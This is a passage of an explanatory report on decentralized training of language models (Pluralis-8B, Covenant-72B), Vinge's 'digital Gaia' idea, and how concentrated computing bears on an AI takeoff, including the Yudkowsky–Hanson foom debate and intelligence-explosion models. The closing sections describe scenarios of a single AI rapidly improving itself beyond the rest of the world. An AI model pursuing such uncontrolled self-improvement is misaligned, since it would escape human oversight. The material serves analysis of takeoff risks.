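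The first obstacle was the size of the intermediate results. For one text, they consist of 4,096 × 5,120 numbers, or 671 megabits at 32 bits per number. Sending them at 200 megabits per second would take more than three seconds, while a GPU in the middle stages typically needed only about 0.28 seconds for its computation.

Pluralis reduced this traffic a hundredfold by changing the model. Locating a point in a room normally takes three coordinates, but two are enough if the point is on a known tabletop. Similarly, Pluralis built the layers so that what they add to a token's 5,120 numbers always lies in a space with about 51 dimensions. A machine sends the 51 coordinates, and the next machine reconstructs all 5,120 numbers exactly. However, the restriction limits what the model can learn. An unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion parameters.

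### Averaging the copies in the background

The copies in a stage process different text, so their parameters gradually diverge. Pluralis corrected this by averaging a different 5% of the parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. A contributor sent about 1,450 megabits per exchange. At 200 megabits per second, that is 7 seconds of traffic in a period of about 16 minutes.

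Training continues during the exchange, so the average is out of date when it arrives. Suppose one copy has a parameter at 1.00 and another has it at 1.40, so the average is 1.20. If the first copy has moved to 1.05 by the time it receives the average, replacing 1.05 with 1.20 would discard the new progress. The machine instead adds the difference between the average and its old value, 0.20, and gets 1.25.

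Because the copies differ slightly, each text also has to go backward through the same machines it went forward through. In a test with a model of about a billion parameters, sending texts back through other copies left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps, a large difference given that the finished Pluralis-8B had a loss of 2.41.

### Absorbing 669 joins and 607 departures

Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting machines that came back. Most of this happened over five weeks, with a contributor joining or leaving about every 40 minutes on average. When a chip failed in Meta's Llama 3 405B run, the whole run stopped. In Agora, trainers check every 30 seconds which machines are available, give more work to fast ones and skip those that don't respond, while the other copies in the stage keep running.

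New machines were harder to handle than departing ones. Each new machine downloaded a saved copy of its stage, which was out of date by the time it arrived and would have pulled the average backward. The machine therefore only received averages for the first 400 steps, then processed text for another 100 without influencing the other copies. At 50 seconds per step, the two phases took about seven hours, so a machine that stayed for only an evening contributed nothing.

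Machines also remove themselves if they fail in two of three consecutive exchanges. Avraham and colleagues chose this rule after deliberately causing failures during training of the billion-parameter model. Training slowed when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed an exchange, and recovered once the failing machines were gone. In the main run, many contributors left at once around step 40,000, which disturbed the loss, but it recovered within a few thousand steps.

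Pluralis controlled admission to the run centrally. It checked each machine's software, hardware and connection, assigned it to a stage, and admitted at most 60 contributors at a time. About 100 machines were working at once, and Pluralis operated 44 of them. It had machines in every stage, so it held the whole model, which no contributor did. It also ran the machines that computed the averages, because a contributor who left partway through would have disrupted the exchange for everyone in the stage.

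More people wanted to take part than Pluralis could admit. Over the run, people asked to join from 612 internet addresses, and 208 of those requests succeeded. That interest was tiny compared with Folding@home's in 2020.

### What the 63% efficiency figure counts

Avraham and colleagues report that Agora reached 63% of the efficiency of centralized training. They measure efficiency as tokens processed per second divided by the combined rated speed of all the GPUs, including Pluralis's own. In steady operation, the run processed about 170,000 tokens per second on GPUs with a combined rating of about 40,000 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 4.2 tokens per 10^12 FLOP of rated capacity. The centralized comparison, training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a cluster of H100s, yields about 6.7.

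The measure covers only speed and leaves out the trainers' computers, the electricity, and any difference in how much the model learns from each token. It also describes the steady state, whereas the average over the full 40 days was about 145,000 tokens per second.

To check learning separately, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model in a single cluster. Its loss was slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's, though they stopped the reference run after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Because the reference used the same restricted layers and partial averaging, the comparison shows that slow connections and changing membership did little harm, but it doesn't show how much harm the restrictions themselves did.

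Contributors' machines did no more work with connections faster than the required 200 megabits per second, so low bandwidth was not what limited them. Machines with higher latency did less work, partly because they also tended to have different GPUs. Contributors' machines usually processed one text at a time, and the GPUs in the middle stages were busy less than about half the time, compared with more than 80% in the stages that Pluralis ran alone.

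### The distance to a frontier run

The rule of six gives 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP for Pluralis-8B, and Pluralis measured 3.1 × 10^22. The table compares the three completed runs with Grok 4, still the largest run with a usable public estimate (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP). The last column shows how long Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site would need for each run at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, Epoch AI's estimate of its speed.

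| Run | Training FLOP | Grok 4 used this many times more | Time at Fairwater Atlanta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6.0 × 10^22 | 8,000 | 3 minutes |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 | 26 minutes |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 3.1 × 10^22 | 16,000 | under 2 minutes |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the newest frontier models have probably used considerably more.

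Agora's speed can be converted in the same way:

6 × (8.6 × 10^9 parameters) × (170,000 tokens per second) ≈ 8.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

That equals the useful output of about 22 H100s in Meta's Llama run, and Fairwater Atlanta is about 34,000 times as fast. The Fairwater estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which inflates the ratio by perhaps a factor of two.

Covenant AI's network was faster. Twenty peers processed about 236 million tokens in a 21-minute round, or 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is about the speed of 200 of Meta's H100s. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the same network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 of Fairwater. The run's 160 B200s could not reach that speed even at their full rating for 16-bit numbers, so the estimate is either too high or includes machines that did not work on this model. Based on the figures from Lidin and colleagues, Fairwater is closer to 4,000 times as fast as the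 network.

### Epoch AI's forecast and the developers' case

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap between them would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI's own estimate from the end of 2025 is five and a half years.

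Growth in 2026 has so far been slower than that trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than the growth of frontier training runs. Twentyfold growth a year would produce a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, and no completed run is known to have come close. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and one large run could change the estimate.

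Epoch AI thinks the main constraint is how many chips such networks can attract, more than the speed of the connections. It used two existing networks to judge the limit:

- A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could match GPT-4's training run in 100 days, but not Grok 4's.
- The machines that run Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, are worth about $30 billion. Spent on AI hardware, that would pay for roughly a gigawatt of capacity and a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times Grok 4.

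If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, they passed the Bitcoin figure during 2026. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training is technically feasible at frontier scale but unlikely to catch up this decade.

The developers had made their case for much larger networks before this forecast. Long (2024), the founder of Pluralis, agreed in *Decentralized Training Looms* that volunteers would not be enough. At its peak, Folding@home had about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta was adding in H100s in 2024 alone. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and Long estimated that they drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, far more than any company's AI chips did. He thought a network that paid people for training could therefore grow larger than any single company's, and that it would win even if each unit of computation cost more, because larger runs produce better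 models.

Long's comparison shows that payments can attract an enormous amount of hardware, but AI chips are harder to attract. A Bitcoin machine can only mine, so its owner has no other use for it. The owner of a B200 can rent it to an AI company, and a training network has to match that price. Bitcoin also pays in newly created coins whose value doesn't depend on the machines producing anything else useful. A training network could do the same for a while, as Bittensor does, but eventually there has to be demand for the model. Pluralis hopes to solve this by never giving any contributor all the parameters, so that the network can charge for use of the model and share the income. AI companies' own sites have also grown. Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts were about 70 times the power Long gave for Meta's 2024 chips, but only 16 times that of the Project Rainier campus in New Carlisle in November 2026.

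Avraham and colleagues also argue that larger models should be easier to train this way. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within them, so the GPUs spend less of their time waiting. This argument is sound but incomplete. Latency matters less for the same reason, but larger stages take longer to download when a machine joins, and more stages mean more trips between machines. Adding copies of a stage can also slow learning because the copies drift further apart, which is why Pluralis chose not to add machines to its slowest stage. The method has so far produced one model of 8.6 billion parameters, and the prediction for much larger ones is untested.

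### Larger runs and announcements since

Some later projects have more parameters than Covenant-72B, but parameter count is a poor measure of a training run that did not finish. Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos, has 100 billion parameters. Cruz describes it as a test of whether the system works. It ran for about two days on 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in five US data centers, then stopped for cost reasons after 1.1 billion tokens. The run used 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the computation for Pluralis-8B. At the run's speed of 9,000 tokens per second, training the model on 20 tokens per parameter would take seven years.

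The test showed that pipeline parallelism over the internet can work for a model of this size. Cruz reports that Orion-100B trained about 65% as fast as it would have on the same chips in one place, not counting the pauses for averaging. Renting a single A100 cost $1.25 an hour, so joining a system like this could be much cheaper than joining Covenant AI's. However, Macrocosmos rented all the machines, which were identical, and left mixed hardware, interruptions and untrusted participants for later tests.

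After Covenant AI left Bittensor, its successors there announced a trillion-parameter model for May 2026, as BlockEden.xyz reported that April. No finished model of that size appears to have followed. The new project, Teutonic, started with a 0.9-billion-parameter model, and its next reported step was 24 billion, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. Under its new rules, participants submit rival models, and whoever has the one with the lowest loss collects the entire reward, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*. This rewards people for improving a model but doesn't require them to train one together, so a participant with a good cluster could do all the work in one place.

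The company 0G promotes DiLoCoX, a training framework that it says scales to 107 billion parameters. 0G contrasts this framework with Covenant-72B, which people can download and use.

Covenant-72B therefore remains the largest completed run of this kind publicly known. Developers who want an open model can instead look for someone to donate a cluster. In September 2026, the research group Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters on GPUs donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. The model uses 23 billion parameters per token and was planned to train on 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). By the rule of six, this takes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. In October, Vance-Law and Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, who interviewed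 36 people building or studying alternatives to concentrated AI, found working systems in almost every area except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training.

### The machines that took part

INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B all ran on data center chips. Pluralis excluded most of these chips to show that smaller machines could handle the training. Of its 330 contributor machines, 55% had one of Nvidia's two best gaming GPUs, the RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. Another 23% had workstation cards, and 22% had the L40S, a data center card that Pluralis allowed. By the end of the run, the L40S was the most common GPU.

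Many of the contributors' machines were probably servers that someone owned or rented for this kind of work, so even the gaming GPUs were not necessarily in people's homes. Contributors needed at least 80 gigabytes of RAM, and the median machine had 504, far more than a gaming PC. The median download speed was 703 megabits per second.

The survey *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes how edge devices such as phones could train language models together by federated learning, with or without a central server. But a phone could not have joined the Pluralis-8B run, which required a GPU with 24 gigabytes of its own memory. It would take 400 million embedded controllers, each running at the generous 100 million operations per second assumed earlier, to match the rated speed of the roughly 100 GPUs that Pluralis used at a time, and none could store more than a tiny fraction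 of a stage.

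## What the cases show about intelligence arising from many small processors

No one has trained a language model on embedded controllers, so the evidence about digital Gaia is indirect and comes from systems with larger and better-connected parts. The table compares these systems with the scenario Vinge described.

| Case | Where training happens | Where the result runs | Who owns the machines | Size of one part | How often the parts must communicate | Who designed the whole |
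| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folding@home | No training (protein simulation) | Volunteers' computers | Volunteers | A PC or game console | After hours of work, and only with a server | Pande's group |
| Llama 3 405B | One data center | Any machine large enough | Meta, for training | An H100 chip | Many times a second within a copy, every six seconds between copies | Meta |
| Gboard's federated models | Phones, later with a first stage in a data center | Phones | Phone users; Google owns the server | A phone | Every few minutes | Google |
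| Qwen3 4B on an iPhone | Data center | The phone | The phone's owner, for running | A phone | Never | Alibaba |
| Google's four-region test | Data centers in four US regions | Research test only | Google | A group of chips that holds the whole model | Each fragment once in many steps | Google |
| Covenant-72B | Servers in many places | Any machine large enough | Many parties | A server with eight B200 chips | Every 20 minutes | Covenant AI |
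| Pluralis-8B | GPUs in many places | Only Pluralis had the whole model | Contributors and Pluralis | A GPU with 24 gigabytes or more | For every text | Pluralis |
| Digital Gaia | In the objects, by implication | The objects | Whoever bought them | An embedded controller | Vinge didn't specify | No one |

When a model is large, machines that each hold only a small share of it have to communicate often. Covenant AI's participants could train alone for 20 minutes because each had enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis used smaller machines, so it had to pass data between them for every text. Folding@home and Gboard combined small machines with rare communication, but Folding@home's simulations were independent of one another and Gboard's models fit on a phone. Digital Gaia would have to combine very small processors, slow links and a large model, and none of these systems comes close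 to that.

Vinge never set out the scenario as an argument. It seems to need four premises:

1. Capability follows total computing capacity.
2. Ordinary networks can make the processors act as one system.
3. Useful learning happens in the processors themselves.
4. No one has to design or own the whole.

### Does capability follow total computing capacity?

This premise fails as stated. In Zorpette and Horgan's special report on the singularity, the science writer John Horgan describes a common estimate that the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, based on a quadrillion connections between neurons, each carrying about ten signals a second. By Hilbert and López's count, the world's general-purpose computers could perform 640 times as many operations per second in 2007. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, those computers could have done all the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in about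 13 hours.

Both comparisons are rough. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that the brain may compute at levels above and below the neuron, which would make its capacity many orders of magnitude higher. But the GPT-3 comparison doesn't depend on any theory of the brain, and nothing like GPT-3 existed in 2007.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in the same report that a general AI might already exist unnoticed on Google's servers, probably the largest computer network of the time. In 2007 he had asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had seen any unexpected emergent properties in its network, and Norvig said it had not. This is only an anecdote, and an unnoticed mind is hard to rule out. But those servers had far more memory and faster links than household objects do, so intelligence should have been more likely to emerge there.

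The scaling laws support the narrower claim that capability rises with the computation used to train one model by a good method. This favors whoever can apply the most chips to a single training run. Embedded controllers would do badly even if capability depended only on total computing power, because by a generous estimate all of them together have less computing power than 13,000 H100s.

### Can ordinary networks make the parts act as one system?

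Intelligence can arise from many small processors for some kinds of work. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, also writing for Zorpette and Horgan, use a camera chip to show when it does not. The chip's million light sensors work independently, so the chip as a whole is no smarter than one sensor. Koch and Tononi were defending a contested theory of consciousness that says little directly about problem solving, but their example is useful without the theory. A billion phones running copies of one model can answer a billion questions at once, but each answer is no better than one phone could produce alone.

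Training one large model requires much closer coordination between processors. A controller with 256 kilobytes of working memory could train about 16,000 parameters at 16 bytes each, so a single copy of Llama 3 405B would need 25 million controllers. Nearly 200,000 of them would share each layer and have to combine their results before the next layer could begin.

Trained models can work together more easily because they can exchange text. A phone that produces 14 tokens per second generates about 56 bytes per second, which almost any connection can carry. Many phones could divide a problem, check one another's work and combine the answers. This is probably the most promising modern form of dispersed intelligence, but the systems in the table did not test it. Its success would still depend on how well the problem divides and how capable each phone's model is, and the models would still have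 been trained in data centers.

### Does useful learning happen in the parts?

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the brain-inspired computing company Numenta, told Zorpette and Horgan's magazine that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, not just on brain size or algorithms. If he is right, the processors in a digital Gaia need something to learn from and a way to pool what they learn.

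Phones meet these conditions for narrow tasks such as Gboard's word suggestions, but training across them was practical only for very small models. The premise therefore partly holds for phones.

Another problem with embedded controllers is that they do different jobs. A thermostat can learn when a family comes home, but that doesn't help a washing machine judge a load of cotton. Federated averaging can't combine what the two devices learn unless someone first gives them a common model. No one has tested whether a network of unlike controllers could build up general knowledge in some other way.

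### Does anyone have to design or own the whole?

The processors can belong to many different owners. Volunteers owned Folding@home's machines, and strangers supplied the servers for Covenant-72B. In every case, though, one organization chose the model or simulation, the data and the rules for combining results.

Each system had a designer, but this is weak evidence that one is necessary, because people built all of these systems for a purpose. The world's networked appliances are closer to a real test. After decades they show no sign of a mind, but most run fixed programs and had no way to develop one.

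In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that evolution shows intelligence can arise without a designer, and adds that an evolutionary process guided by a programmer should be far more efficient. Vinge also drew on evolution in a 1996 essay, where he described bacteria as a library of solutions some four billion years old, because they pass genes between very different types and seldom lose what worked. He thought corporations preserve the knowledge of losing competitors in a similar way.

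Intelligence can arise without a designer in bacteria because those with useful genes leave more descendants. Appliances don't undergo this kind of selection. Manufacturers choose the controller for next year's washing machine, usually looking for a cheap one, and have no incentive to favor controllers that contribute to general intelligence. Intelligence without a designer is therefore possible in principle but untested in appliances, and there is little reason to expect it within decades.

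The same essay has Vinge's most detailed picture of a distributed mind, a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes. But many of those nodes are already superhuman, so the essay describes life after the singularity and doesn't explain how small processors could bring it about. Vinge also expected a node to have a separate identity when only low-bandwidth links joined it to the rest, so he too thought a single mind needs fast connections between its parts.

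### The best case for digital Gaia

Vinge presented digital Gaia as a possibility, not a forecast, so it isn't a failed prediction just because something else happened first. His window for the singularity also runs until 2030. But in 2010 he called digital Gaia a credible path, and a credible path needs a mechanism for learning. His notes don't describe one.

Low-communication training is a more substantial defense, because it has greatly weakened the bandwidth argument. Epoch AI calculated that training DeepSeek-V3 over home connections with the standard method would take about 5,000 years. Exchanging updates every 100 steps, with 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, would cut the traffic 800-fold. If this worked for a model that large, the exchanges would take under seven years on the same connections, and under five months on fiber with gigabit upload speeds.

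Memory then becomes the obstacle. The calculation assumes that every participant holds a full copy of the model, which takes about 10.7 terabytes during training. That would fill the working memory of about 41 million of the controllers described above. Splitting a copy among the controllers would require the constant communication that low-communication training avoids. These methods therefore offer little help in training on devices such as washing machines, though they help a great deal with large servers.

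The third defense is that brains are made of slow parts, so slow processors and slow signals evidently don't prevent intelligence. A nerve signal lasts about a millisecond and may take ten milliseconds or more to cross the brain, which is similar to the delay between two homes on the internet.

The number of connections separates a brain from a household network. Horgan's figures of 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion connections give each neuron about 10,000 connections. If each connection carries ten signals a second, a neuron receives 100,000 signals every second. Suppose 100 billion controllers replaced the neurons and sent each signal as a separate internet message. Each message's header, which carries the address, takes at least 160 bits, so every controller would receive at least 16 megabits of headers per second. A house with 50 controllers would need at least 800 megabits per second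 for the headers alone.

Engineers could reduce this by bundling signals or by having each controller do more work between messages. The brain, which runs on about 20 watts, has a better solution. Most of its connections are very short, and each leads to a fixed place, so a signal needs no address. In this respect, a rack of closely wired chips resembles a brain more than a city full of appliances does.

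### The signs Vinge proposed

Vinge's most specific sign of a coming singularity, which he gave in replies to critics in about 1998, was how people program their largest systems. If they kept to conventional, deterministic software engineering, he would bet against the singularity. If the most powerful hardware ran "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that within ten or fifteen years people might best describe such systems in animal terms. Neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, within that period. Their behavior comes from training, and developers often can't predict it from the code.

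The signs against it included repeated failures of very large systems and difficulty coordinating distributed computing. Vinge imagined a law that would explain such failures, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", but didn't claim it was true. Under this law, the maximum effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. With base-10 logarithms, software could reach an effectiveness of 3 on hardware rated 1,000 and 6 on hardware rated a million, so a thousandfold improvement in hardware would only double the maximum effectiveness of software.

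AI training has somewhat similar diminishing returns, since each further reduction in loss takes a much larger increase in computation. But a logarithmic law would not have stopped progress while hardware grew exponentially. If capacity rises tenfold every two years, its base-10 logarithm rises by one in the same period, so improvement is slow and steady.

Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) lists demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law as another warning sign. The opposite has happened with AI chips. Their combined capacity more than doubles each year, while Moore's law is usually taken to mean a doubling every two years. In the 1993 essay, Vinge expected automation to take over higher-level jobs, technology to cause real unemployment and ideas to spread faster. He repeated the unemployment sign in the later replies.

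All of these would be signs of a singularity by any route, so they can't be used to tell digital Gaia from AI in data centers. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) comes closest to giving a sign specific to digital Gaia. It describes a world in which every object can identify and locate itself and communicate with nearby objects. Phones and tracking tags do part of this. But a network could do all of it and still only keep track of objects, without being intelligent.

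Cutting the links to data centers would be a better test. If the appliances in a town kept their abilities and went on gaining new ones, those abilities would have to come from the appliances' own network. A smart speaker that can't answer a question when its internet connection fails is evidence that the abilities come from data centers instead.

### Bostrom on networks as a route to superintelligence

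In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assessed a related route, mainly people joined by organizations, software and the internet, which is closer to Vinge's Internet scenario than to digital Gaia. In his account, the members' abilities, communication overhead and the distortions of human institutions limit such a group. It does best on problems that divide into parts which members can solve in parallel and check separately. Folding@home worked on that kind of problem.

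Bostrom also considered whether the internet could "wake up" and become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He found it hard to believe that this would happen spontaneously, because engineering intelligence deliberately had proved so difficult. He thought it more plausible that many people would improve search, data formats and software agents over many years, until one final ingredient set off rapid growth, but he noted that this would overlap with ordinary AI research. He thought better networks might eventually produce a weak form of superintelligence, but were more likely to help people create a stronger one by other means.

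Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, wrote in her summary of this part, *SRG 4* (2014), that most of the routes probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end. In the discussion, one reader argued that a team of people with ever better AI has no upper limit. Another answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Similarly, when appliances seem intelligent because they run or consult a model from a data center, most of the intelligence comes from the model.

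Bostrom's assessment has held up well. The web supplied much of the text that language models learned from, and it let researchers share methods and code. When large-scale training turned out to be one of the things AI had lacked, companies copied the web's contents into data centers and trained models there. He did not predict this, but he remarked that very fast minds that needed to interact often might move into the same building to avoid delays.

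### Accidents, methods and lasting causes

Some of the causes of concentration could easily have been different. AI developers were lucky that video game players had paid for decades of GPU development. Without those chips, powerful AI would probably have come later, but companies would still have had reason to build AI chips for servers, as Google did with its TPUs.

The supply of web text had more effect on where models were trained. If most useful writing had stayed on private devices, or if courts had stopped companies from copying it early on, language model developers would have had the same reason as Gboard's engineers to train where the data was, though they might instead have bought text or paid people to write it. Investment mattered at least as much. In 2020 Folding@home's volunteers had more raw computing power than any AI training run, and it took hundreds of billions of dollars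 to put data centers so far ahead. With less money, frontier models would have been smaller, and volunteer networks might have stayed closer to the computing power needed to train them.

How often machines must exchange results depends on the training method. Researchers have reduced the traffic between copies of a model by a factor of several hundred, and no known law prevents further reductions.

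Distance is a lasting constraint because better equipment can remove other delays but not the time light takes to travel. Light needs 20 milliseconds to travel through 4,000 kilometers of fiber, more than 2,000 times the delay Epoch AI assumes for a link inside a data center.

Moving data a long way also takes more energy. A home router that draws 10 watts while sending Llama 3 405B's weights for 30 hours uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours. A link inside a server, which might plausibly use 10 trillionths of a joule per bit, would need about 65 joules for the same transfer, roughly 1/17,000 as much. The comparison overstates the energy the transfer adds at the router, which would draw most of its power anyway, but it also omits the energy used by the rest of the internet. The electricity for one transfer costs a few cents, which becomes a serious expense when training repeats the transfer a million times.

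Batching and the fixed cost of training also give large operators an advantage. Better network links would not remove it, although neither batching nor training requires a single site or owner. An idle phone can still be the cheapest place to run a small model, but a washing machine's controller doesn't have the spare capacity to run one.

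## What concentrated computing implies for the speed and location of a takeoff

The causes that kept training in data centers will probably last for some years, so a takeoff would most likely begin at a few large sites. This doesn't tell us how fast it would go or whether one developer would get far ahead of the others.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about both questions on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated again in person in June 2011. The exchange became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. Yudkowsky and Hanson mainly disagreed about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom".

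*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant within weeks or hours, and by "local" he meant within one project while the rest of the world barely advanced. He thought one AI would improve itself, become better at making improvements, and soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

Hanson expected growth to spread across the whole economy. He thought that useful knowledge consists of many small pieces and that firms get most of theirs by trading, copying and hiring, so no single project could outgrow all the others combined. Growth could still be very rapid. In his 1998 model of an economy in which computers run emulations of human brains, output doubled in a matter of months.

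Concentrated computing supports Yudkowsky's view in one respect. A developer that finds a better training method can apply it to hundreds of thousands of chips at once, without waiting for suppliers or customers to adopt it. Much of the feedback can happen inside one company.

But that company depends on the rest of the economy for its chips, money and training text, as Hanson would have expected. Knowledge has also kept spreading, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Most of the economy, however, rents AI capability from a handful of developers, which fits his view less well.

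In this debate, a "local" takeoff is one that happens within a single project, not necessarily in a single place, so the size of data centers can't show whether a takeoff would be local. Five rival developers could each have a giant site, or one developer could spread its chips over twenty sites. Progress since 2008 has taken years, not weeks, but this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction of a fast takeoff, because AI systems have done a large share of AI research only since about 2025.

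### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is about the fastest of three feedback loops Forethought described that year. In each loop, AI improves something used to make better AI.

| Loop | What AI improves | What each round needs | How long a round takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Training methods, data and code | Chips in existing data centers | Days for a small change, three months or more for a long training run |
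| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Chip factories, then data centers to install the chips | Many months to years |
| Chip production | The number of chips factories can turn out | New factories, machines and power supplies | Years |

The software loop most resembles Yudkowsky's scenario, since a single developer could run it on the chips it already has. The other two loops need cooperation from many companies. For example, a firm in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, using machines from a firm in the Netherlands. Growth through those loops would be slower and more like Hanson's scenario.

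The software loop, in which AI systems help develop better AI, has started. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The paper's 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work at first hand but also have a stake in how the public sees it. The authors judge that productivity gains are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress would be compressed into months or less.

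Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on two opposing effects. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a common model of it:

rate of improvement = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β), with *L* = *C* × *A*.

Here *A* is the efficiency of the AI software, *C* is the amount of computing power, and *L* is the research labor AI supplies by running that software with that computing power. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, the rate of improvement is proportional to *A*^(1+λ−β).

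Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. The exponent is then 1.2, so each doubling of the software's efficiency multiplies the rate of improvement by 2.3 and raises the percentage growth rate by 15%. If λ were 0.3 instead, the exponent would be 0.9, and each doubling would lower the percentage growth rate by 7%. Percentage growth accelerates only when λ is greater than β, so researchers check whether the ratio *r* = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

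*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* from historical data. Chan and colleagues report its central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

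### The time each round takes

Ord points out that this model treats improvement as continuous, as though every gain immediately sped up research. In practice, a developer has to finish a round of improvement, such as training a new model, before the gain can help with the next round. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time the speed is infinite.

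Now suppose no round can take less than three months. The rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, so after four years the computers are 32 times as fast. From then on their speed doubles every three months, a sixteenfold increase per year, but never becomes infinite. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink toward zero fast enough. He doesn't expect real growth to reach infinity, and uses the result to find what would stop an acceleration.

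A minimum length also doesn't rule out an extreme takeoff over a year, so Ord's result offers little reassurance to anyone worried about one. If four three-month rounds multiplied capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, capability after a year would be 1,024 times the starting level.

The location of the chips affects the speed of a takeoff. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do the training computation for Grok 4 in about 19 days. Covenant AI's network of up to 20 servers would need about 200 years. A software feedback loop that includes large training runs can therefore run quickly only at large sites. Chan and colleagues mention that developers can shorten each round by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, which takes less computation, but they add that no one knows how far this can go.

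### Whether a fixed stock of chips would slow the software loop

The usual argument against a software-driven takeoff is that AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers with nothing to test their ideas on would soon run out of useful work. Forethought examines this argument with a formula that economists use for production from two inputs:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1−α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

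*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is computing power and *L* is research labor, all measured as multiples of today's level. The weight α, which Forethought sets at 0.5, measures how much computing power matters relative to labor, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, so with *K* fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ).

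| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labor | Pace with a million times the labor | Maximum pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |

Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used a figure of about −0.4, from US manufacturing, to argue that a software-driven acceleration would soon end. With that value, even unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold.

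Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the relationship in AI research. They studied what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). Labor can replace chips well enough to avoid a ceiling if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

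Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory estimates of σ. When they measured computing power directly, σ was 2.58. A 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 28% rise in computing power per employee, so developers seemed to substitute easily between employees and computing power. But experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments near the size of a full training run a developer had the computing power for, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

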